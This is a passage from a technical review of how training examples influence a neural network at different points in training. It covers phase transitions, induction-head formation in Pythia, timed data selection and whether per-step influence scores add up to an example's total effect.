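Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the posterior can give more weight to a simple but less accurate solution at first and to a more accurate one later. Suppose the accurate solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its $\lambda$ is 20 higher. The posterior then gives the two solutions equal weight at about 19,800 examples. Around that point, the odds shift from 99 to 1 for the simple solution to 99 to 1 for the accurate one within about 1,000 examples. This abrupt change is a phase transition, and the two regions are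 its phases.

During the transition, the posterior is a mixture of phase $U$, with probability $\pi_U$, and phase $V$, with probability $\pi_V$. Let $a_U$ and $a_V$ be the average losses on $z$ in the two phases, $b_U$ and $b_V$ the average losses on the query, and $C_U$ and $C_V$ the covariances inside each phase. The average product of the two losses is $\pi_U(C_U+a_Ub_U)+\pi_V(C_V+a_Vb_V)$. Subtracting the product of the overall averages, $(\pi_Ua_U+\pi_Va_V)(\pi_Ub_U+\pi_Vb_V)$, leaves

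$$\mathrm{Cov}=\underbrace{\pi_UC_U+\pi_VC_V}_{\text{within phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(a_U-a_V)(b_U-b_V)}_{\text{between phases}}.$$

The between-phase term is close to zero when one phase is much more likely than the other, and it is largest when the phases are equally likely. Suppose the covariance is 0.1 in both phases, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the loss on $z$ by 2 but raises the query loss by 1.

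| Probability of phase $V$ | Within phases | Between phases | Score of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

More weight on $z$ helps the query slightly inside either phase, but at the transition it mainly makes phase $V$ more likely, which hurts the query. The score is negative whenever the less likely phase has a probability above about 5%. If $V$ had been better for both examples, the score would instead have peaked at 0.6. Lee and colleagues propose using such peaks to find the examples that characterise a transition, since the peak is highest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases. The score's sign can also change permanently if the covariances inside the two phases have opposite signs.

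This derivation is harder to apply to their measurements because the split describes a posterior that covers both phases, while the sampler starts at one checkpoint and $\gamma$ keeps it nearby. If the phases are far apart, the samples will all come from one of them and the between-phase term will be missing. A peak in the measured score is therefore consistent with the two-phase account but could have another cause.

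### Eight objects and fifteen features

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a model of how a network learns categories. They used eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine, each with a list of 15 features. The objects form a hierarchy of living things, divided into animals and plants, with the animals divided further into mammals and birds. The researchers trained a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units to map each object to its features, using all eight objects at every step for 10,000 epochs.

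Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, and the mathematics is simple enough to show why. If $s$ is the strength of a distinction in the data and $g(t)$ the strength the network has learned by time $t$, then

$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g(0)},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at $s$. With $g(0)=0.001$, a distinction of strength 2 is half learned at $1.9\tau$, and a distinction of strength 1 at $3.5\tau$. The split between animals and plants is stronger than the split between mammals and birds, so the network learns it earlier.

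While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, giving the dog example more weight improved the network's performance on the sparrow and worsened it on the pine. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, giving the dog more weight worsened performance on the sparrow. The dog's influence on the cat and on the penguin was similar at first and then diverged. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the categories branched apart.

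Lee and colleagues compared the covariance with a formula for influence derived from the growth curves above. They also compared it with the results of retraining without the dog for the whole run, recording the resulting change in the loss on every other object throughout training. All three measures showed the same rises, falls and changes of sign.

The agreement with retraining is partly due to selection, because the main comparison used the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining results. Correlations changed smoothly as the settings varied, which makes a lucky match less likely. The ordinary influence function, with a constant added to the Hessian, also showed the pattern when computed at successive checkpoints. The change of sign in this network is therefore well supported, but it isn't specific to the Bayesian method. The ordinary influence function's formula contains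 no posterior or phases, so the fact that it reproduces the pattern doesn't confirm that a mixture of phases causes the peaks.

Removing the dog for the whole run can't show when its presence mattered, so Lee and colleagues also removed single objects for 100 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. The removal changed the losses most when it coincided with the peak in measured influence. A high score at a checkpoint therefore marked a period when training on the example had a large effect.

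That effect may not last. The network has enough capacity to fit all eight objects, and after the gap it trains on all of them again. If trained to convergence, it should reach almost the same solution whichever 100 epochs lacked the dog. The experiment is evidence about how the network learns, but only weak evidence about the solution it ends up with.

### Induction patterns and delimiters in Pythia

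Lee and colleagues measured influence between types of token in a language model, Pythia-14M, which has public checkpoints from many points in training. They used 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile and sorted the tokens into classes, such as word endings, opening delimiters, closing delimiters and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text, so a model can predict the second token by copying it from the earlier pair. The group score for two classes is the average correlation between the losses of their tokens, excluding pairs of identical tokens.

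Scores between induction tokens began to rise after only 128 training steps, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. This matches earlier work on Pythia, which found that the induction circuit starts to form at about the same time and is strongest at about the same step.

Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but soon began to hurt each other as the model learned to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues also divided the delimiters by type. Later in training, opening and closing brackets of the same type came to help each other for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses. The two classes as a whole had a negative score even though these matching brackets had positive scores, so how a group's score changes during training depends on how the researcher forms the groups.

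The public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how the induction circuit forms. Lee and colleagues therefore trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for 20,000 steps. They tested it on artificial sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared a token, so their repeated halves had only induction in common.

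Correlations between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off, while correlations that involved the unrepeated halves stayed low. This is probably because once a single circuit predicts all the repeated tokens, any displacement that damages the circuit raises all their losses together. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the model's *induction score* is a standard measure of how strongly they carry out induction. This score began to rise just before the correlations did, so in this test the correlations reflected a circuit that was already forming and did not predict it in advance.

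The training data didn't contain these artificial sequences, and the sampler's gradients came only from the Pile, so the scores don't measure any effect the sequences had on the model. The scores show that the model processes the sequences similarly, and Lee and colleagues infer from this that training on one would affect the other. Lee and colleagues didn't check the Pythia token scores by retraining. The fine-tuning test by Kreer and colleagues is a reason for caution, because the method only weakly predicted the results of retraining on a model of the same size.

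### Upweighting the same data at different times

In one experiment that did change the training, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer (the standard architecture for language models) for 15,000 steps on text from the Pile. In each of six runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during one 500-step window. The windows began at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. A control run had no upweighting. All the runs shared the same starting parameters and data order, so any differences came from the timing.

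In the control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and the induction score peaked at about step 9,000. Upweighting in the earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming. The window that began at step 2,000 had little effect, except that the induction score stayed high for longer after its peak. Upweighting in later windows sped up learning. In the windows that began at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score jumped during the upweighting, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

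These results roughly follow the covariance between induction tokens in the control run. The covariance was low in the early windows, which Lee and colleagues interpret as interference between the tokens. It rose slowly for the first 2,000 steps and quickly after that, when upweighting began to help.

This is the paper's best evidence that the same data can help or harm depending on when training uses them, but it rests on one run per window and one curve. Lee and colleagues sometimes relate the outcome to the level of the covariance and sometimes to how fast it changes, and six windows aren't enough to determine which predicts it better. All the windows closed before the control run formed its induction heads, so the experiment shows that upweighting can come too early but doesn't test whether it can come too late.

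Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the weight of induction tokens throughout training in a similar 3-million-parameter model, using four random seeds per setting. They chose the tokens with a related sensitivity measure. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or two at the normal weight.

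Their quadruple weight also covered the earliest steps, where Lee and colleagues found that upweighting did harm. Perhaps the later benefit outweighed the early damage. Or the damage in the timed experiment may have come from the sudden return to normal weights at the end of the window. Neither paper tests this.

### Bayesian learning and SGD

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with SGD or Adam. Lee and colleagues use Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training and test its predictions on networks trained in the usual way. They call the missing link between Bayesian learning and actual training the main theoretical gap in their work. Wang and Murfet likewise describe the idea that SGD finds the solutions a posterior favours as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

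Wang and Murfet also provide some evidence for it. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of parentheses, using data that two rules explained equally well. A model could check the nesting or only count the opening and closing parentheses to see whether the numbers match. They then added strings that raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solution, so the theory predicts that fewer models will learn to check nesting. All 100 retrained models learned to count. Average accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

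They also intervened in the opposite direction, adding strings meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Both solutions' coefficients fell instead, the nesting solution's by more. Average accuracy moved in the intended direction, rising to 0.497, but not by the mechanism they had planned.

This evidence concerns which solution training reaches, not when the data arrive, and the Bayesian idealisation is weakest on timing. A posterior multiplies together one factor per example, so the order of the examples does not affect it. Time enters the theory only as the number of examples seen so far. If a Bayesian learner counted induction tokens four times over during one window of 500 steps, its posterior at step 15,000 would not depend on which window it was, apart from differences between the texts in each window.

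In the real runs, the early windows delayed or disrupted the circuit and the later ones sped it up. The theory can explain why a learner would be more sensitive to some data at one moment than at another, but any lasting difference between the windows comes from the optimizer's path, which the theory leaves out.

### Examples the model has not yet seen

At an early checkpoint, training has not used most of the data, but Lee and colleagues can still define the influence of unseen examples because their score is a derivative with respect to an example's weight. For an example that training has already used, the derivative describes a small change around a weight of 1. For an unseen example, the weight is 0, and the derivative describes the effect of introducing it. The sampling method can handle both cases because it records losses on one set of texts and takes gradients from a separate set.

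This reply shows that the score is well defined, but its meaning is different for an example the model hasn't seen. The score then forecasts what the model would gain from the example, which can't have caused anything the model does at that checkpoint. This forecast is useful for choosing what to train on next. Explaining why the checkpoint behaves as it does requires excluding unseen examples, which in turn requires a record of what training had used by then.

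### From a checkpoint to the final model

The sampler settings affect whether a checkpoint score is closer to an example's immediate effect or its long-run effect. If $\gamma$ is much larger than the curvature, the inverse $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$ is approximately $I/\gamma$, so the score is approximately proportional to the product of the two gradients at $\theta_t$. This is the first-order step credit up to a scaling factor, extended to examples outside the batch. If the curvature is much larger than $\gamma$, the score approximates the change after the model has settled into a new minimum near the checkpoint.

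In the Pythia token experiments, $n\beta$ was 256 or 1,024 and $\gamma$ was 500 or 1,000, so the switch between the two regimes happens roughly where the curvature of the average loss is between 0.5 and 4. In flatter directions, the scores mostly reflect the immediate effect of a step.

Neither regime accounts for the training that actually follows, because the checkpoint score, like the step credit, omits the factors $I-\eta H$ for the remaining steps. An example's influence can therefore have a large peak even if the example has almost no effect by the end of training. A small early effect can also matter a great deal if it determines which circuit forms.

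Lee and colleagues study the course of training in its own right, and warn that adding up scores of opposite sign can hide an example's role in a particular stage. Checkpoint scores don't need to predict the final loss for that purpose, but anyone using them to explain a finished model needs evidence that they predict lasting effects. The timed ablations and upweighting runs show that some peaks mark periods when an intervention has a large effect. Neither experiment tests whether the size of a checkpoint score predicts how much the final query loss changes when training omits the example at that point.

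## How much early and late effects of the same data differ

Scoring an example separately at each stage is worthwhile only if the examples' relative scores change during training. If all the scores rise or fall together, one number for each example and one for each stage are enough to describe them all.

### Common time effects and interactions

Suppose a method scores two examples, A and B, early and late in training. The scores could follow any of these patterns:

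| Pattern | A early | A late | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Common scale | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Crossover | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With a common shift, both examples lose 2 points and A stays 1 point ahead. With a common scale, both late scores are a third of the early ones, and A's score is still twice B's. In either pattern, a researcher could recover all four scores from one score per example and one shift or factor per stage.

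In the crossover, A helps more early and B helps more late. Both totals are 4, so a score summed over the run doesn't show the difference. Adding the same amount to every score in a stage, or multiplying them all by the same factor, can't reproduce it either. The effect of time depends on the example, which statisticians call an interaction. Only this pattern requires a separate score for each example-time pair.

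Raw differences would also make the common scale look like an interaction, because A falls by 4 and B by 2. Ranking the examples within each stage avoids this, since adding the same amount to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Noise in the scores also lowers tau, so a low tau between early and late scores is evidence of an interaction only if repeated estimates for the same stage agree much better.

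Training for a single epoch uses each example once, so no example is used both early and late. Averaging the scores of different random batches can then reveal a time effect common to all the data, but not an interaction between the data and time. To find an interaction, researchers have to score the same example at several times, compare groups of similar examples that appear throughout the run, or move the same data to another time and train again.

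### Three phases in a pretraining run

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and used data value embedding to estimate how much each batch affected the final model's loss on the Pile's validation set. They divided each score by the learning rate at that step. The scores were very high for a short time at the start, while the loss was falling fast. They then dropped and stayed low for a long time before rising gradually in the later part of training. The scores followed the same three phases for GPT-2, both when it was trained on 1% of the Pile and when it was trained for three epochs on WikiText-103.

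Wang and colleagues explain the phases by the size of the gradients. Gradients are large at first and shrink quickly during roughly the first 2,000 steps, so the earliest uses of the data move the parameters a lot. The curvature, which in the Gauss-Newton form consists of squared gradients, shrinks even faster, so later steps cancel less of that movement. After step 2,000 the gradients shrink only slowly. Each use then initially moves the parameters by a similar amount, but earlier uses lose more of their effect because more training steps follow them.

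This is a common time effect. Each point on the curve averages over a batch of 16 random texts, so the curve doesn't show whether a particular text would have scored differently at another time. The effect can still distort comparisons between texts. In one test with GPT-2 on WikiText-103, the query was a copy of a training text about a military video game. After the second and third epochs, the original had the highest score of all texts, as expected. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked above it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the original having been used during the basin. Correcting for the common time effect would take one number per step rather than one per pair.

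Dividing by the learning rate also affects the shape of the curve. The actual effect of a use is proportional to the learning rate, which in this run rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The division therefore raises the scores at both ends, where the learning rate was low. If the warm-up was linear, a use at step 200 had a tenth of the maximum learning rate. If the cosine curve ended at zero, a use nine tenths of the way through the decay had 2.4% of the maximum. The normalised curve shows how sensitive the final model is to a push of fixed size at each step, but it doesn't show that the last texts affected the model more than those in the middle.

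The first-phase scores are also in doubt because they come from the SGD formula, but the run used AdamW. AdamW scales down large gradients, so the large early gradients moved the parameters less than the formula assumes.

The late rise doesn't occur in every run. When Wang and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, the scores didn't rise at the end. The scores did rise when they trained the pretrained model for three epochs on WikiText-103, which they explained as overfitting on a small dataset.

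### Selecting data only at certain times

If the start and end of training matter most, choosing good data should help most then. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-410M on the Pile with online data selection. At each selection step, the program drew twice as many texts as it needed, compared each text's gradient with that of a small validation batch, and trained on the half with the most similar gradients. The comparison needs extra passes through the model, so running it throughout training takes a lot of compute.

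Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting at every step, and cut the extra computation more than fivefold. Selecting only in the initial phase, less than 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement.

These runs used real learning rates, so they support the importance of the start and end of training without relying on the normalised scores. Selection was also more useful at those stages, which suggests that the gap between good and bad texts is wider there. The average curve can't show this. A wider gap is what we would expect under a common scale, which multiplies every text's effect by the same factor. Under a common shift, which adds the same amount to every text's effect, the gap would stay constant and selection would be equally useful at every stage.

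The runs give no evidence of a crossover, because the program recalculated the similarities with the current model at every step. Nobody checked whether it would also have chosen the early texts late in training. For this kind of selection, a schedule for when to use computation is enough.

### Text domains that change places

Even in a single epoch, texts from the same domain appear throughout the run, so the early and late effects of a domain can be compared. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used in-run Data Shapley, which credits each example with a share of the immediate change in the query loss. They added up the credits by domain over the first 10,000 steps of training GPT2-small, with a mathematical text as the query. ArXiv papers received far more credit than their share of the dataset would suggest. The credit for general web pages was positive in the first few steps, quickly turned negative,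 and ended near zero. The researchers hypothesise that general text first teaches the basics of language, such as grammar, and becomes less relevant as the model turns to specialised topics.

Shrinking every score by the same factor can't turn a positive score negative, but subtracting the same amount from every score could. ArXiv is also so far ahead overall that the result doesn't establish that any two domains changed rank. The query was mathematical, which favours mathematical text, and another query might have produced a different pattern over training.

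Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tried to remove the dependence on a query. They score an update by how much closer it brings the parameters to where the run eventually ended. If $d_t=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ is the update at step $t$, its score is

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\,d_t^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\|d_t\|^2.$$

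The score is high when the update points towards the final parameters, and the last term subtracts something for its size. Assuming SGD, the update is a sum of parts $d_{t,z}$, one for each example in the batch, and each example receives

$$2\,d_{t,z}^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-d_{t,z}^\top d_t.$$

These shares add up to the whole update's score. In practice, Nishida and colleagues evaluated the gradients only at public checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart, and treated every example in between as if training had used it at the preceding checkpoint.

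The study covered 18 training runs. Six trained Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and twelve trained smaller models from the PolyPythia suite, which repeats the Pythia recipe with different starting parameters and data orders. The examples for each interval all came from the data used for training in that interval.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score was highest at about step 40,000 of 143,000 and lower at both ends. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1% of examples pushed the model away from its final parameters for most of the time. Near the end, 8 to 10% did. The curve of the average score has almost the opposite shape to the three phases Wang and colleagues described. The runs and definitions differ in many ways, but one reason is probably that Nishida and colleagues keep the learning rate in the score, which lowers both ends. But they found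 no simple relationship between the learning rate and the score, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence for an interaction comes from ranking examples within each interval. Nishida and colleagues sorted texts into 26 domains, took 100 from each, and checked which domains made up the top and bottom 5%. In the first half of training, science and computing texts made up a large part of the bottom group. Later their share of the bottom group fell and their share of the top group tended to rise, while books and literature became more common in the bottom group. A shift or rescaling common to all examples can't produce this change, because it would leave the ranks the same. The pattern was broadly the same at all six model sizes and with different random seeds, apart from one run that other researchers had already identified as faulty.

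The hardest fifth of the texts, those the largest model predicted worst, received about 20% of the normalised score early in training, 25% in the middle and about 20% later. The easiest fifth's share fell to 15% in the middle. This pattern does not fit a simple curriculum that moves from easy to hard texts.

The crossover from literature to science did not consistently appear when Nishida and colleagues repeated the ranking with TracIn-style scores, using held-out texts from four domains as queries. The results depended heavily on the query's domain. Early in training, texts from that domain were strongly overrepresented at the top of the ranking, and this became weaker later. When the query was a literature or leisure text, science and computing texts were concentrated at the bottom early on.

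Nishida and colleagues' score also depends on a reference point, because the final parameters take the place of the query. Using step 140,000 as the reference instead of the last step hardly changed the rankings (a rank correlation of 0.997), but using much earlier steps changed them markedly. In the three-step run, which ended at 0.625, the use of $y$ pulled the parameter back from 0.5 to 0.25 and scores −0.125. If training had stopped right after that step, the final parameter would have been 0.25 and the same use would score +0.0625. So the crossover shows that science texts pointed more towards the final parameters in the later part of training. It doesn't show whether they also improved the model's performance more at that point.

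### Early and late rankings of single examples

Small models can train for many epochs, so researchers can compare the early and late effects of the same example. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) does this in two ways.

In the more direct experiment, they picked 256 training examples. For each example and each epoch, they retrained for that epoch without the example and recorded the change in loss. They then standardised the results within each epoch, which removes any common shift or scale, and grouped the examples by how their relative effect changed over training. Depending on the dataset and the model, between 65% and 98% of examples were stable, meaning that they kept roughly the same relative position. For a neural network trained on MNIST, 67% were stable, 21% gained influence, 10% lost it and the rest fluctuated.

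The Dynamic Influence Tracker estimates such changes without retraining, for any window of training from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$. It compares the real run with a run that never uses the example, and asks how much the removal effect changed between the two ends of the window:

$$\text{window score} = R(t_2)-R(t_1),$$

where $R(t)$ is the removal effect measured at step $t$. The calculation uses the same backward pass as Hara and colleagues' method, with one vector that starts from the query gradient at $t_2$ and another that starts at $t_1$. At every use of the example, the program multiplies the difference between the two vectors by the example's gradient, and the learning rate and batch size scale the result. Scores of successive windows add up to the removal effect for the whole run.

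A window score therefore includes changes in the effects of earlier uses of the example, as well as the effect of using it during the window. In the three-step run, the removal effect of $y$ is 0 after the first step, −0.156 after the second and −0.039 after the third. If each step is a window, the window scores of $y$ are 0, −0.156 and +0.117. Training didn't use $y$ in the last window, but its score there is positive because its earlier harm to the query partly faded.

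Xu and Wu divided training into early, middle and late stages at points where the loss curve changed, and computed Kendall's tau between the early and late rankings:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EMNIST (digits and letters) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.78 means that 11% of pairs changed order between the two stages, and a tau of 0.15 means that 43% did. Xu and Wu call the correlations consistently low, which is fair for MNIST but not for 20 Newsgroups, where the early ranking predicts most of the late one.

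Part of the change may be noise. The MNIST network's tau had a standard deviation of 0.21 over 16 runs, larger than tau itself. The effect of removing an example changes little late in training, so small errors can reorder the examples. The comparison with full retraining also covered only the whole run, where the estimates for the MNIST network correlated with the measured effects at 0.90 to 0.98. As with SOURCE's segments, accurate estimates for the whole run don't guarantee accurate estimates for parts of it.

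Logistic regression on MNIST had the lowest tau, although its loss is bowl-shaped and long enough training would lead to the same solution whatever the order of the examples. An example's ranking can therefore change a lot during training even when timing has little effect on the model that training would eventually reach.

A ranking that changes during training can still help find mislabelled images. Xu and Wu flipped the labels of some images of the digits 1 and 7 and counted how many of the flipped images ranked among the most harmful in each window of training. With 51 labels flipped, scores from the first epoch identified 41.5 on average for a convolutional network, scores from the whole run 46.2, and scores from the last epoch 48.7. For logistic regression, scores from the last epoch identified the fewest, 42.9, compared with 48.7 for the whole run.

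### One run under three definitions

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The table compares Nishida and colleagues' measure with the exact step credits and removal effects of the three-step run, which has a constant learning rate.

| Use | Immediate change in query loss | Removal effect at the end | Approach to the final parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of $z$ | 0.375 | 0.055 | 0.375 |
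| Use of $y$ | −0.156 | −0.039 | −0.125 |
| Last use of $z$ | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The early use of $z$ is worth more than the late use when measured by the step credit or the approach to the final parameters, but less when measured by the removal effect. Whether data matter more early or late therefore depends on the definition of the effect, and a claim about either is incomplete without the time of measurement, the query and the treatment of the learning rate. Two studies that find the same pattern using different definitions don't necessarily confirm each other.

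### Moving the same data to another time

Experiments that change when a model sees certain data, and then compare the finished models, avoid most of these problems because they measure real training outcomes, including everything the optimizer does. They change the timing of large groups of texts, so they can test whether the effect of timing depends on the kind of data, but not whether it differs between single examples.

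*Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reported that upsampling domain-specific datasets (increasing their share of the training mixture) at the end of pretraining improved performance. A gain over an unchanged mixture shows that extra domain data help late in training, but not that they would have helped less earlier. Testing that requires giving the model the same data at different times.

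*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) later mixed code into the pretraining data at several starting points and in several proportions, and measured the loss on held-out code. A high proportion of code gave the largest gains when it was introduced early, but it was harmful when introduced late, and a smaller proportion then worked better. A larger proportion also did not make up for a later start, since results got worse from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. The effect of timing therefore depended on the amount of code, and later was not always better, even for domain data.

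In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), every model saw the same specialised data exactly once, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it mixed into pretraining and the rest in a separate stage afterwards. Models fit the data better at first when it was concentrated in the later stage, but exposure during pretraining made the ability hold up better when the model later trained on something else. The best split lay between the extremes. Whether late or early exposure looked better depended on when the researchers measured the result. This is the same difference as between step credits and removal effects, on a much larger scale.

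Other data work best at the beginning of training. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models on abstract data called Stack before, during or after ordinary language pretraining, and then fine-tuned each on question answering. Stack training had its own optimizer, and the language schedule paused while it ran, so inserting it midway did not use up steps of language training. Training on Stack first gave the largest average gain over language-only pretraining, inserting it midway gave a smaller gain, and adding it at the end gave none, even with the best learning rate tried.

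Early data can also do lasting damage. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) pretrained models in two phases and varied only the early data. Models that started on text from outside the target distribution ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that started on English. The gap remained at 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters when the amount of data grew with the model.

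These results suggest a crossover, with abstract data most useful at the start of training and domain data useful near the end. But the experiments used different models and tests, and each changed the timing of only one kind of data. A proper test would change the timing of two kinds in the same experiment.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used the time at which a model learns each token to choose its training data. They tracked the loss on individual validation tokens throughout pretraining and fitted each with an S-shaped curve:

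$$\ell_i(t)\approx c_i+\frac{d_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}.$$

The loss on token $i$ stays high, falls by $d_i$ around the learning time $\tau_i$, and then stays at $c_i$. About 96% of the fall happens within $4/\lambda_i$ steps on either side of $\tau_i$, so each token contributes to the fall in average loss only during a limited period. Learning times were similar across random seeds.

They then changed the training mixture for a chosen interval of the run, giving more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn in that interval and less to texts that contributed little to it. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This suggests that a text's effect depends on when the model trains on it, since a weighting built for one interval should suit another less well if the model learns different tokens at different times. Testing that directly would require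 using the same weighting at several stages and comparing the gains. The improvement is also modest, and it is in the speed of learning. A text that is useful late in the run might also have been useful earlier if the model had first trained on other data.

The effects of training examples can also differ in when they appear and whether they last. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters to study abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, replaced the responses in those examples with abstentions, and compared the models throughout training with a run on unmodified data in the same order. Rewriting the examples ranked as most helpful for abstention often caused a large early change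 that then faded, while rewriting those ranked as most harmful could have an effect that emerged gradually and kept growing. Two groups whose effects are equal halfway through a run can therefore differ at its end. The pattern varied between models, and in Gemma3-4B rewriting the harmful examples didn't produce the largest final change. Because rewriting changes the content of the examples, these results are weaker evidence about the effects of the original ones. When they deleted or upweighted the same examples instead, the effects were small and inconsistent.

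### Model size

The evidence on single examples comes from the smallest models. Xu and Wu measured early and late rankings with logistic regression and small neural networks. They also used their method to find mislabelled images after one epoch of fine-tuning a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, but they did not compare stages in that model. The three phases and the timed selection runs come from language models with at most 410 million parameters.

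Nishida and colleagues analysed models with up to 12 billion parameters, but they checked their checkpoint approximation only on the smallest, which has 70 million. They retrained that model over three intervals and saved every step. The rank correlation between exact and approximate scores was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. The approximation is weakest in the early period, and half of the claimed crossover depends on the scores from that period.

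Their results also suggest that the timing depends on model size. Several shifts that happened midway through training in the larger models came later in the smaller ones, and the changes tended to be less pronounced in larger models. A schedule tuned on a small model, such as selecting data in the first 2,000 steps, may therefore target the wrong steps on a large one.

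## Adding step scores into one score per example

An example's effect can depend on when in training it is used, but many decisions concern the example as a whole. Someone deciding whether to delete a document, or how much to pay its owner, needs one number for it. Adding up the scores from each use of an example gives such a number, but the sum equals the example's total effect only for some kinds of score.

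### Which scores add up

Suppose training used the example $z$ at $k$ different steps. Give each use its own weight, which is 1 in the real run and 0 if training leaves that use out. The final query loss is then a function $F(w_1,\dots,w_k)$ of these weights, and the effect of removing the example altogether is $F(0,\dots,0)-F(1,\dots,1)$. To first order, this is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j},$$

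with every slope taken at the real run. Each term is also the first-order estimate for removing that one use, so the estimates for single uses add up exactly to the estimate for the whole example. Bae and colleagues use this when they write the total derivative as a sum over steps. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the terms still add up after averaging over random batches. But this only means that the estimates agree with each other. Their total can still be far from the effect that retraining would show.

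Step credits add up by construction, and so do Xu and Wu's window scores.

The actual removal effects of separate uses generally don't add up. With two uses, the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the two single removals by

$$F(0,0)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(1,1).$$

This is zero only if removing one use has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

### The three-step run without either use of $z$

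In the three-step run, training uses $z$ (target 1), then $y$ (target 0), then $z$ again, and the query loss ends at 0.070. Without either use of $z$, the parameter never leaves 0, because it already sits at the target of $y$. The query loss stays at 0.5, so removing both uses raises it by 0.430. None of the sums gives this number:

| Score | First use of $z$ | Last use of $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
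| First-order removal estimate | 0.047 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Removal effect, one use at a time | 0.055 | 0.211 | 0.266 |
| Exact step credit | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.586 |
| Removal effect, both uses together | – | – | 0.430 |

The single removals sum to too little because the two uses overlap. If only the first use is missing, the parameter is 0.25 too low before the last step, and the last use of $z$ halves that gap. If the last use is missing too, the gap is not halved. Removing both uses therefore lowers the final parameter by 0.625, while removing only the first lowers it by 0.125 and removing only the last lowers it by 0.375. This overlap accounts for 0.117 of the 0.164 difference between 0.430 and 0.266. The other 0.047 comes from the curvature of the query loss, which makes one large shift raise the loss more than two small ones combined.

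A model's repeated uses of one document over many epochs can overlap, as two documents that teach the same fact can, so the sum of the step scores can understate the document's effect. The sum can also overstate it. If a model needs two exposures to learn a fact, removing either one loses the fact, and the sum counts that loss twice.

The step credits of $z$ sum to 0.586, which is more than the effect of removing all its steps together, because they leave out the harm done by $y$. In the real run, $y$ moved the parameter back from 0.5 to 0.25 and received a credit of −0.156. It could do this harm only because $z$ had already moved the parameter, so removing $z$ removes the harm as well, and the effect of the joint removal is 0.586 − 0.156 = 0.430.

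The Shapley rule can also divide the joint effect among the uses. With $y$ always present, the first use of $z$ lowers the final loss by 0.219 if the last use is absent and by 0.055 if it is present, so its share is the average, 0.137. The last use gets 0.293 in the same way, and the two shares add up to the joint effect of 0.430. But the calculation requires a training run for every combination of uses, or 1,024 runs for one example seen in ten epochs.

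### When opposite effects cancel

The influence of one example on another can change sign during training. Lee and colleagues point out that methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which add up contributions over the whole run, may therefore let contributions from different stages cancel out. An example that helped at one stage and hurt at another could get a total near zero, just like an example that never had an effect. They did not measure how often this happens.

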